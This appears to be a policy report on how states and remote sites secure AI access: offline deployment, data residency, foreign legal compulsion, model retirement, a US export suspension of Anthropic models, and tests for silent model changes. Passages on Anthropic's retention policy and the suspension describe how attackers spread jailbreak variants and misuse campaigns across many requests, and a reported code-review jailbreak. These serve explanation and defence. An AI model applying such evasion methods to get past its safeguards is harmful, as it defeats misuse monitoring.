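A ship or an embassy first needs to find out how bad its connection gets. Hosted text models need little bandwidth. A request of 2,000 tokens and an answer of 500 come to about 10 kilobytes of English, which a 64-kilobit-per-second line transfers in 1.25 seconds. A slow satellite connection is therefore enough for hosted access, except with images, audio or video. Kobuke explains that the American military speaks of "denied, degraded, intermittent, and limited bandwidth" environments. A hosted text model works in degraded and limited-bandwidth environments, and in intermittent ones except during interruptions, but not in denied ones.

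Some products only partly remove the need for an outside connection. Google's single server covers interruptions of up to 30 minutes. Cirrascale's server loses the model in a power cut, which matters on a ship, where the generators may fail at the same time as the antenna.

Google Cloud Dedicated protects a country whose connection to Google breaks, though it does not help a ship that cannot reach the country. A local company runs a separate copy of Google's cloud and has the right to review and approve everything that enters or leaves, including updates. The company can keep the system running for up to 12 months without any link to Google, as 葉 reported in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (2026). Google plans to add Gemini but has given no date, and in France and some other strictly regulated places each deployment will need its own approval.

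A site that must keep working when its outside connection fails needs to run the model locally. Microsoft's *Building sovereign AI at the edge* describes modular data centres, made with the American company Armada, for remote or mobile use. They switch between satellite, mobile phone and radio links, and Foundry Local keeps running models on site when all those links fail. Microsoft says deployments of Azure Local, the underlying software, can start with one machine, so the power and space available at the site determine how large a model it can run.

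A large ship or a disaster headquarters with its own generator could hold frontier-sized weights. At 8 bits, the 1.05-trillion-weight model needs four of a server's eight B300s, so the crew could lose several GPUs and still run it, with less memory for conversations. Repairs at sea may take weeks, so this spare capacity matters more than extra speed. An embassy has the power, but its staff may have to leave in a hurry. A developer of closed models would hesitate to leave a copy there, but the theft of an open-weight model would not matter because anyone can download it.

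A smaller local model is the better choice for many sites. Software sends each request to the hosted model and switches to the local one if no answer arrives within a few seconds. The two models respond differently to the same instructions, so someone has to write and test prompts for both. Staff should work with the local model for a day every month or so, so that they don't first discover its weaknesses during an emergency.

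These sites can recover part of the loss by using a hosted model while the link works and switching to an on-site model, usually a weaker or older one, when it fails. Holding frontier weights is better only where the site can power and cool the server needed to run them.

### Portable devices

A well-equipped laptop has 128 gigabytes of memory, which is less than one bit for each of the model's 1.05 trillion weights. Quantisation alone cannot make the model fit. In 2022 Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer of the University of Washington found, after tens of thousands of tests, that 4 bits per weight gave almost the best accuracy for a given amount of memory. Below that, a user generally does better with a smaller model than with a more heavily compressed one.

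Developers can make a smaller model by pruning a larger one, which removes the parts of the network that contribute least. NVIDIA researchers shrank a Mistral model to 8 billion weights by pruning it and then training what remained by distillation. Stored with the scaling factors described above, 8 billion weights take 4.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good phone. Shrinking a trillion-weight model to a similar size would be a reduction of more than a hundredfold. For reductions that large, developers usually train a small model from the start, often on text generated by a large one.

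Several developers publish such models. OpenAI says that gpt-oss-20b, with 21 billion weights, runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many ordinary laptops have. OVHcloud's *Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that its Olala mini runs on one server without GPUs and writes instant answers for 3 million queries a day at Qwant, a French search engine. This is a vendor's account, and the model runs on a server rather than a handheld device, but it shows how much a small model can do on a narrow task.

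Small models know fewer facts and make more mistakes in long chains of reasoning. Retrieval partly makes up for the missing facts, since the device can store manuals or maps and search them offline. Translation, transcription, reading scanned documents and similar tasks need little general knowledge, and they make up most of the AI services on Google's portable appliance, a case that two people can carry but that does not run in transit. The US Air Force has deployed the appliance for work up to the Secret level, according to Kobuke. A customer could also run a small open model in the appliance's machine learning environment, if the three server blades are fast enough.

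A few closed models run on small devices. Google puts Gemini Nano on some Android phones, where apps can call it without a connection. App developers cannot see or change the weights, and Google decides which phones get the model.

Nobody can run a closed frontier model on a portable device, and neither managed fine-tuning nor a dedicated instance changes that. Frontier weights would not fit on the device even if the user held a copy. The holder could use them as a teacher to train a smaller model, but that takes a data centre and a training team. For nearly everyone else, the practical choice is a small open-weight model, tuned for the task before the device leaves the building.

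## Keeping data within one's own jurisdiction

Every request to a hosted model carries the user's text to servers that someone else runs. Providers respond to worries about this with data residency, a commitment about the country or region in which they store data, process it, or both. A buyer has to ask four separate questions about such a commitment:

- Where does the provider store the text?
- Where does the model process it?
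- Who can read it?
- Whose courts and agencies can force someone to hand it over?

A provider can promise to receive requests in a region without promising to process them there. *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (HKU SPACE, 2026) describes an Amazon cloud customer whose engineers wanted to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The customer's compliance team required the model to run in London and would not accept a London address that passed requests on to another region. Amazon's staff first tried Anthropic's newest connection, ran into a limitation, and went back to an older one. A strict location rule can therefore limit which features a customer gets.

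### Where copies of a request arise

When an official at a finance ministry pastes a confidential memo into a program that calls OpenAI's API with its default settings, the request travels encrypted, but a server has to decrypt it before the model can process it. OpenAI promises in-region decryption only for requests sent to its American and European addresses. It may also keep several copies of the text. The table is based on the company's guide to its data controls as of November 2026. Zero data retention, in the last column, is an agreement that the provider will not save prompts and replies after answering.

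| Copy | How long OpenAI keeps it | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cached intermediate values, encrypted, on the GPU server | Up to 24 hours | Wait; zero retention does not rule it out |
| Abuse-monitoring log, which may include the prompt and reply | Up to 30 days, or longer for legal or safety reasons | Apply for zero retention or a lighter form of monitoring |
| Saved reply, which one of the main interfaces stores by default | At least 30 days | Switch off saving |
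| Uploaded files, search indexes and tuning data | Until the customer deletes them | Delete them; zero retention does not cover these functions |
| Images or files that a scanner flags as possible child abuse material | Until someone has reviewed them, with no stated limit | Nothing |
| Text sent to another company's tool | Whatever that company decides | Avoid the tool |
| Account, billing and usage data | No stated limit, possibly outside the region | Nothing |

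Some of the copies of data that providers keep longest are files uploaded for managed fine-tuning. A ministry that wants a model to write like its best officials might upload thousands of their letters to OpenAI, which keeps the file until the ministry deletes it.

The last row carries a hidden risk because OpenAI counts the schema of a structured output, the template of fields for the model to fill in, as usage data instead of customer content. A schema with a field called "accounts to freeze before the announcement" could therefore leave the region even if the memo stays, so developers should give such fields generic names.

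### What the five companies promise

The companies' commitments differ most on processing. OpenAI lets API customers store content in ten regions but commits to regional processing in only three: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A British or Australian customer's data can therefore be stored at home but processed abroad. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, customers who buy directly can confine processing to the United States or allow it anywhere, but can store data only in the United States. A European government that wants Claude to run in Europe has to buy it through a cloud company. Anthropic explains that the address or profile the customer selects there determines where the model runs.

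For Amazon, the table also draws on *Data retention* in AWS's Bedrock documentation. The entries for Google and Microsoft rest mainly on their French managers' sworn testimony to a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). Spoken assurances are less precise than contract terms, so a buyer should get written confirmation of those two rows.

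| Provider | Regional storage | Regional processing | Retention | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (API) | Ten regions | United States, Europe, and the UAE for a few models | 30 days by default; zero retention with approval | Usage data; OpenAI can end zero retention for particular models |
| Anthropic (direct) | United States only | United States, or anywhere | Deletion within 30 days; zero retention by agreement | At least 30 days by default for its strongest models |
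| Amazon (Bedrock) | Customer chooses the region | Depends on the connection used | Customer chooses a mode, one of which saves nothing | Bedrock blocks requests to models that require retention if the customer has not allowed it |
| Google Cloud | Customer chooses the location | Depends on the connection used | Has logged some prompts to check for abuse, with exemptions | Retention for Anthropic's strongest models |
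| Microsoft | EU and EFTA countries, for European customers | The same area, though global capacity can run elsewhere | Has logged some prompts to check for abuse, with exemptions | Retention for Anthropic's strongest models |

EFTA is the European Free Trade Association, which includes Switzerland and Norway.

Keeping processing in one region costs more and can limit the choice of model. OpenAI and Anthropic charge 10% extra for it on their newer models. OpenAI offers data residency for its GPT-6.1 models only in the United States and Europe. In November, it listed three models for its main text interface in the UAE, none from the GPT-6 family.

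The same company may also make different promises for different products, so an official who read only OpenAI's API guide would expect more than the company promises for ChatGPT Business. OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored* explains that customers can choose where their conversations are stored, but that OpenAI keeps safety and abuse-monitoring data in the United States and does not commit to processing requests in the chosen region.

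### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company usually deletes API prompts and replies within 30 days unless it needs them to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. Some organisations had agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering that arrangement for its strongest models. Fable 5 customers had to accept 30 days' retention, even if they bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

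Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company retains data because some attempts to bypass a model's safeguards show up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through, and each version looks like an isolated mistake. Attackers can also spread spying and extortion campaigns over many requests. To find these patterns, Anthropic's software needs to compare requests over days or weeks.

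Anthropic says its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, the software flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Flagged conversations can be stored for longer than 30 days. The location of the copies also changed. Amazon warned customers at launch that retained data would leave its security boundary, but by October Anthropic said copies made through Amazon's and Google's model services stayed in those companies' clouds.

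Customers objected to the data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the model and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt it. In September Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers will be able to keep the monitoring data in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software will still scan recent traffic, but it will send its warnings to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee will need to read anything.

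The rule still applies by default, so the headline on Willing's article goes too far. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models subject to it, which in November 2026 included Fable 5.1 and 5.2 and the restricted Mythos versions. Claude Opus 5.5 is not on the list. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal work until the replacement is ready, but Anthropic can change or withdraw this concession.

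Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the company's claim that its new system offers protection equivalent to zero retention. The system does give customers more control over stored copies. But the model still processes their text on servers they do not run, and Anthropic's software still analyses it, so customers have to trust that the software sends out only warnings.

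OpenAI has reserved a similar power. It can tell a customer with a zero-retention agreement that a particular model no longer qualifies, and then keep that customer's prompts in encrypted logs. Its staff may also read the prompts its software flags if OpenAI considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A state that depends on zero retention should ask for a contract that extends it to future models, or at least gives the state enough notice to move elsewhere.

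### A court order that stopped deletion

Courts can also override a promise to delete data. The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted evidence from ChatGPT's logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). On 13 May 2025 she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on (quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison).

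OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap, wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the order covered the free and individual paid versions of ChatGPT, its Team version and ordinary API customers. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for universities, or API customers with zero retention, whose text OpenAI had never stored. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to users, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected the objection. Belanger reports in *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* (2025) that he pointed to OpenAI's user agreement, which allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings.

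The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the parties' agreed terms on 9 October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to 89 listed website domains, wherever the users were. One of the domains belongs to the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper.

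OpenAI stored Europeans' logs too while the order was in force, or the later exception for them would have been unnecessary. An American court, in a dispute between American companies, had thus made OpenAI keep chats deleted by people who had no part in the case. OpenAI said in October 2025 that only a small legal and security team could open the remaining logs, and that it was not handing them to the newspapers "at this time".

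Zero retention was the protection that worked, and a government agency using the ordinary API would have been unprotected. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current terms still make an exception for data the law requires them to keep.

### What American law can compel

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that the warrant did not reach data abroad, and the dispute went to the Supreme Court. Congress settled it in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act. According to ActuIA, a French news site about AI, American authorities can demand data from any company under American jurisdiction, even if the company stores it outside the United States. The company must have possession, custody or control of the data.

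On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement took evidence from Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). According to Heise's *Not sovereign*, the discussion concerned data Microsoft receives through UGAP, the central purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public institutions. PPC Land, a digital marketing news site, reports that a senator asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's explicit approval. He said he could not. ActuIA reports that Microsoft's representatives also said they would provide the data if compelled.

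In May 2026, another French inquiry, in the Assemblée nationale, questioned Microsoft, Google and Amazon about the matter. Microsoft's Corine de Bilbao replied that the Act does not permit general access, and that a judge has to find probable cause that the data contain evidence of a specific serious crime. She said Microsoft challenges the requests in court and cannot hand over readable data if the customer holds the encryption keys. She also said it had never disclosed data belonging to a European public administration, and had disclosed a private company's data once in the previous three years.

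Amazon's Arnaud David said that Amazon had never given the American government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. He argued that the law covers only data a company can technically reach, and that Amazon designs its servers so that its staff cannot reach customers' data. Google's Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes said that Google complies with judges in every country where it operates. French authorities alone send it about 15,000 requests a year, and it answers 80% of them.

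Cyrielle Chatelain, the member of parliament leading the inquiry's work, asked three times whether the companies would have to hand over data once all appeals had failed. Microsoft and Amazon gave no clear answer, which she took as a yes. She also pointed out that Washington had used legal tools created to fight terrorism to sanction judges of the International Criminal Court, which makes assurances about "serious crimes" less reassuring. The inquiry's president, Philippe Latombe, doubted that companies could publish exact totals when some requests are secret.

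His doubt matters most for section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The CLOUD Act serves criminal investigations, whereas section 702 has let American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with American companies' help and without a separate warrant for each target. A foreign ministry is a more natural target of section 702 than of the CLOUD Act. Google's witness said that American rules prevent the company from giving details, and that it publicly reports only a range of 0 to 500 requests. De Bilbao said that Microsoft has committed in its contracts to challenge these orders as well, and that it once won such a case.

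The evidence suggests that American companies rarely disclose foreign governments' data under the CLOUD Act, but that none can rule it out. There is much less evidence about intelligence collection, and most of the evidence concerns stored emails and files, not prompts to AI models. Countries other than France are also exposed. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* cites an earlier warning by the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, that American authorities can demand data that Microsoft and Amazon store in the United Kingdom.

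Choosing a company from another country changes which courts have power over the data, but some court will still have that power. De Bilbao noted that under a 2023 EU regulation on electronic evidence, an authority in one member state can order a cloud provider to produce data wherever it is stored.

### What a government's prompts reveal

A government might accept the risk that someone reads one of its documents but underestimate what a reader could learn from all of its requests together. For example, one finance ministry might make four requests in the same week. On Monday an official asks for a comparison of how Iceland, Cyprus and Greece restricted withdrawals during their banking crises. On Tuesday another asks for a translation of a letter to the International Monetary Fund. On Wednesday someone drafts answers to questions from customers who cannot get into their bank, and on Thursday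 a speechwriter edits a televised address for Sunday evening. The first request uses only public information and none of them mentions a decision, but anyone who saw all four would expect the banks to stay closed the following Monday.

Anthropic justifies its 30-day rule by saying it can recognise a spying campaign only by looking across many requests. The same kind of analysis would work on a government's ordinary traffic.

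The provider also receives a large amount of text. If 5,000 officials each send 20 requests a day of 2,000 tokens, it receives 200 million tokens a day, or about 1,500 books. A 30-day log covering 22 working days would hold about 34,000 books' worth. Much of this would be repetition, because retrieval software attaches passages from the ministry's archive to each request, but over time those passages would reproduce the parts of the archive that officials consult most. Agents add more text, because during a task they read files and systems that no official would have pasted into a chat window.

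Someone who cannot read the prompts or responses can still learn from the traffic. OpenAI's residency commitment does not cover usage data, which includes the number and timing of requests and the accounts that send them. An observer could infer unusual activity from a sudden rise in requests from a defence ministry's logistics department at three in the morning.

Users can replace names with codes, though the provider can still see the subject matter. They can divide work among several providers so that none sees everything, or draft the most sensitive documents with an open-weight model on their own servers. No witness at the French hearings described an intelligence service reading another government's prompts through a provider, but if this happened under section 702, the provider would probably not be allowed to disclose it.

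### How far a regional or dedicated instance helps

A regional service from an American company stores prompts, replies and files in the region. It also processes them there only if the contract covers processing and the region supports the model the customer wants. Reserving throughput does not by itself change where data is stored or processed, because the capacity may come from a global pool.

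Zero retention and customer-held encryption keys reduce the number of people who can read the text, but the provider still can. Encryption protects stored copies, but the servers must turn each prompt into readable tokens before an ordinary hosted model can use it. Encrypted hardware enclaves, which hide Gemini's weights from the owner of a sealed server, could also hide prompts from the provider. This would close most of the gap if providers offered enclaves for their strongest models and the customer trusted the chip's maker.

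Storing data in a local cloud region does not settle whether a foreign court can order its disclosure, because that also depends on who operates the servers. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in January 2026, with European staff and no operational control from outside the EU. Amazon still owns it, so a court might have to decide whether an American parent controls data that only its European employees can reach.

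France has gone further by letting French companies run American software. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, runs Google's technology, and Google has an observer's seat with no vote or veto. Orange and Capgemini founded a similar company, Bleu, to run Microsoft's technology. In December 2025, S3NS obtained the French security agency's SecNumCloud certificate, which the state reserves for providers beyond the reach of foreign law. Google's witness acknowledged that Google itself could never qualify. But Google has yet to add Gemini to these partner-run clouds, so customers who gain this legal protection may have to use other models.

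A sealed server in the customer's own building does better than a cloud region on all four questions, because the text never reaches the provider's data centre. The customer still has to find out what the server reports to its maker besides proof that nobody has tampered with it.

| Question | Regional service from a foreign provider | Sealed installation on the customer's premises |
|---|---|---|
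| Where is the text stored? | Recovered, except for usage data | Recovered |
| Where does the model process it? | Recovered only in regions that support processing | Recovered |
| Who can read it? | Partly recovered, through zero retention and the customer's own keys | Recovered if only the customer's staff or a trusted local company runs it |
| Whose courts can compel disclosure? | Not recovered | Largely recovered, since the provider holds no copy |

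Anyone who holds an open model's weights can match the last column and inspect everything the server sends out. They lose part of that advantage on a rented American server, because the cloud company, which is subject to the CLOUD Act, may then hold the prompts.

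## Keeping the model available and unchanged

The US government can order an American company to hand over a customer's data, and in June 2026 it used a different power to make Anthropic stop serving two models. A provider can also retire a hosted model, drop a customer, or change the model without telling anyone. Organisations that test a model before relying on it have the most to lose. A hospital that spends four months checking how a model summarises patient records wants to keep using that same model afterwards, preferably for years.

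### Retirement

Providers retire old models partly because each one occupies GPUs that could serve a newer one. OpenAI sets a minimum notice period for each type of model.

| Type of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Generally available | Six months |
| Specialised variants, such as those for chat or programming | Three months |
| Previews | Much shorter, for example two weeks |
| Any model, if safety or compliance requires a faster retirement | As much as is reasonably possible |

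GPT-5 is a typical case. OpenAI released it in August 2025 and announced on 11 June 2026 that the model would shut down on 11 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). After that date, a program that still requests GPT-5 will get an error. The model will have been available for 16 months, which is short for a public body that buys software on five-year contracts.

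OpenAI has given less notice for previews, such as the three months that users of the GPT-4.5 preview got in 2025. The notice periods are a general policy on a documentation page, so a buyer who depends on them should have them written into the contract.

Moving to a new model can also raise the bill. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Terra as the replacement for GPT-5 mini. At the prices TecAdmin lists, an office that sends a billion tokens a month and receives 100 million would pay $1,500 a month for Terra, up from $450 for GPT-5 mini. A cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, would cost $150, but the office would have to test whether it was good enough, and retesting often costs more than the tokens.

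Google redirects requests for some retired models to newer ones instead of returning an error. From 1 December 2026, it sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The customer's program keeps running, with no error message to alert the staff, on a model they may not have tested. Its answers and prices differ from those of the old model.

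Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, so a customer should check the dates given by the company it buys from.

### When a provider drops a customer

Providers can also cut off one customer while continuing to serve everyone else. OpenAI tried to do this to Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool. Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end the contract on 12 November and would not supply any future models.

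OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided for.

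Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Developers could have kept using them in Cursor with their own OpenAI accounts, or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud.

OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. On 12 November it extended access without a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra, OpenAI's strongest model. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says that the deal strengthens the rules on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither company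 disclosed the financial terms.

Cursor still spent 96 days without knowing whether it could keep offering these models, even though it was a large customer with other suppliers. A state could face the same problem if it buys access through an IT contractor and another company acquires that contractor. The state should ask for a contract that keeps the service running after a change of ownership, or at least gives it enough notice to test a replacement.

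### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly for hacking. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and only about 50 organisations could use it, according to Computer Weekly.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
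|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department restricts them; Anthropic switches both off for all customers |
| 15–17 June | G7 leaders discuss the restrictions at Evian in France |
| 26 June | The department lets a small group of organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

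The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday. It was an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a company that a particular product needs an export licence without first publishing a new rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence for any export, re-export or transfer within a country, including to any foreign person worldwide. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American law can treat giving a foreigner inside the United States access to controlled technology as an export.

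In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no way to identify foreign users in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. American customers lost a model they were still legally allowed to use. Anthropic's other models kept running.

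Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations depended on it. If the order had come a year after launch, customers might have already built the model into payment systems or hospital software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

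### The reasons on each side

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. He cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology with possible intelligence uses. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. A jailbreak that worked broadly could have given anyone the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for a few approved organisations, which would have been a serious reason to act quickly.

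Anthropic denied that this jailbreak worked broadly. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a specific body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak.

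Anthropic also said that government agencies, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly. It argued that no company can currently prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

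More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, but the company was defending its own product, and outsiders could not examine the government's evidence. DW reports that the terms for ending the restrictions included a commitment by Anthropic to detect and address security risks proactively. That could mean that the government had found a real weakness, or that it accepted a promise of good conduct in place of proof. Anthropic was also already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk.

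Customers had no part in the dispute. Whoever was right, they got no notice and no way to appeal.

### Reactions abroad

The G7 leaders met three days after the order. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a research institute in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". French president Emmanuel Macron discussed access with the other leaders and with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

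G7 leaders considered giving selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to three diplomats cited in a Reuters report, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (Arab News, 2026). The plan would let G7 countries use the models to defend their computer systems against rivals such as China. Macron expected progress within weeks, but the United States then lifted the restrictions for everybody. DW describes the organisations that had regained access to Mythos 5 early as American cybersecurity firms, so allies had to wait.

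A trusted partner would have more certainty than an ordinary foreign customer, but its access would still depend on American permission. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto concluded that G7 members intend both to cooperate with Washington and to build up their own AI.

In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked the British government whether dependence on American companies made the country vulnerable. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, said that Britain should build strength in technologies that other countries need, but she did not directly address national security. By August, the Cabinet Office had told the business department to assess urgently what would happen if British consumers and companies lost access to frontier models, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026). The Cabinet Office expected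 results within weeks.

An organisation can roughly estimate its own loss. If a model saves each of 5,000 officials half an hour a day, losing it for the 12 working days between 12 June and 1 July would mean 30,000 extra hours of work. Switching to an older model would reduce that loss. The estimate leaves out automated services, which may stop.

The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) described the suspension as a wake-up call for Europe. Sharinee Jagtiani of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, suggested to Computer Weekly that European countries work more closely with others in a similar position, such as Canada, Japan and India.

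African governments have less to bargain with. Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, a policy institute in Washington, writes that they learned of the order from the news. She considers four responses:

- Requiring providers to run models on local servers would reduce delays but offer limited protection, because American export controls generally follow the company and the technology wherever the servers are.
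- Buying from Chinese companies would replace one foreign dependence with another.
- Building African models could take five to ten years.
- Negotiating as a bloc could begin at once, though African institutions move slowly.

Abdillahi considers joint negotiation the most urgent. She compares the suspension to American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, when foreign customers often got deliberately weakened products. Open-source alternatives made those controls hard to enforce, and commercial demand and pressure from Europe also helped end them. Open-weight models could play a similar part today.

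### Testing whether a model has changed

A provider can change a hosted model while keeping it available to customers under the same name and address. It may point the name to a newer version, store the weights at lower precision, or rewrite the hidden instructions it adds to each request.

Technical faults can also change the answers. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that three infrastructure bugs had made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. In the worst hour, one of them sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Answers also often differ between hosts of the same model. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford University found that 11 of 31 commercial services running Llama models gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights by more than chance would explain.

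The customer of a closed model can check it for changes by comparing its current answers with its earlier ones, even without published weights to compare. Suppose a ministry uses a model to sort letters into categories. It keeps 400 letters whose correct categories it knows, and tests the model on them when it approves the model and again a month later. The model gets 360 right the first time and 332 the second.

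Even an unchanged model gives some different answers on a second run, because the software picks tokens partly at random. The ministry therefore counts the letters whose result changed.

| | Right a month later | Wrong a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Right at approval | 319 | 41 |
| Wrong at approval | 13 | 27 |

If the model had not changed, a flip from right to wrong would be as likely as a flip from wrong to right, like heads and tails. Statisticians call the comparison McNemar's test, and calculate

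z = (41 − 13) / √(41 + 13) = 3.8

If nothing had changed, a value this far from zero, in either direction, would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 comparisons, so the ministry can be fairly sure that something has changed.

A stricter threshold is sensible for a test that runs every week. With a threshold of one in 100, an unchanged model would cause at least one false alarm in 41% of years, compared with 5% at one in 1,000. But at the stricter threshold, a test of 400 letters detects only falls of about six percentage points or more. Detecting a two-point fall even half the time would take about 3,700 letters.

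The ministry can add a cheaper test that looks for any change in the model, good or bad. It asks the model a question with several reasonable answers, such as "Name a European city in one word", 500 times. If the model answers "Paris" 310 times at approval and 250 times a month later, the difference is again too large to be due to chance.

The choice of test cases matters as much as the arithmetic. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98% in March to 2% in June, using a test that contained only primes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University showed that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "not prime", whatever the number. GPT-4's behaviour had changed a great deal, but the test was a poor measure of its ability. The ministry's test letters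 should therefore include plenty from each category. The ministry should also run them at the same time of day, since heavy traffic can affect quality.

None of these tests requires the weights, but they cannot show what caused a change. Someone who holds the weights can check a file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, and know within minutes whether any weight has changed.

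### Pinned versions and dedicated capacity

Pinning a version protects a customer if the provider switches a model name to a different model. OpenAI includes a date in each snapshot's name, for example gpt-5-2025-08-07. Names containing "latest" can point to a different model from one month to the next, so they are unsuitable for programs that need stable answers.

Pinning normally covers the model's weights, but the bugs at Anthropic show that a customer's answers can get worse while the weights stay the same. A contract should therefore also require notice before the provider changes the numerical precision, the hidden instructions or the content filters. The provider will want an exception for urgent safety fixes, which the customer can accept if the provider has to report each fix within a day.

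A pinned version lasts until its retirement date. A customer that needs it for longer can try to buy dedicated capacity, which OpenAI offers in some cases after a shutdown. The best time to ask is before signing the first contract, because once the retirement notice arrives, only the customer is under time pressure.

### Several providers

A customer that can switch between two providers does not need either to be perfectly reliable. If each service is down 0.5% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for about 13 minutes a year. This estimate does not hold if a single event can stop both, and the US government can issue orders to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A state worried about such orders needs a second provider outside American jurisdiction or a model that it runs itself.

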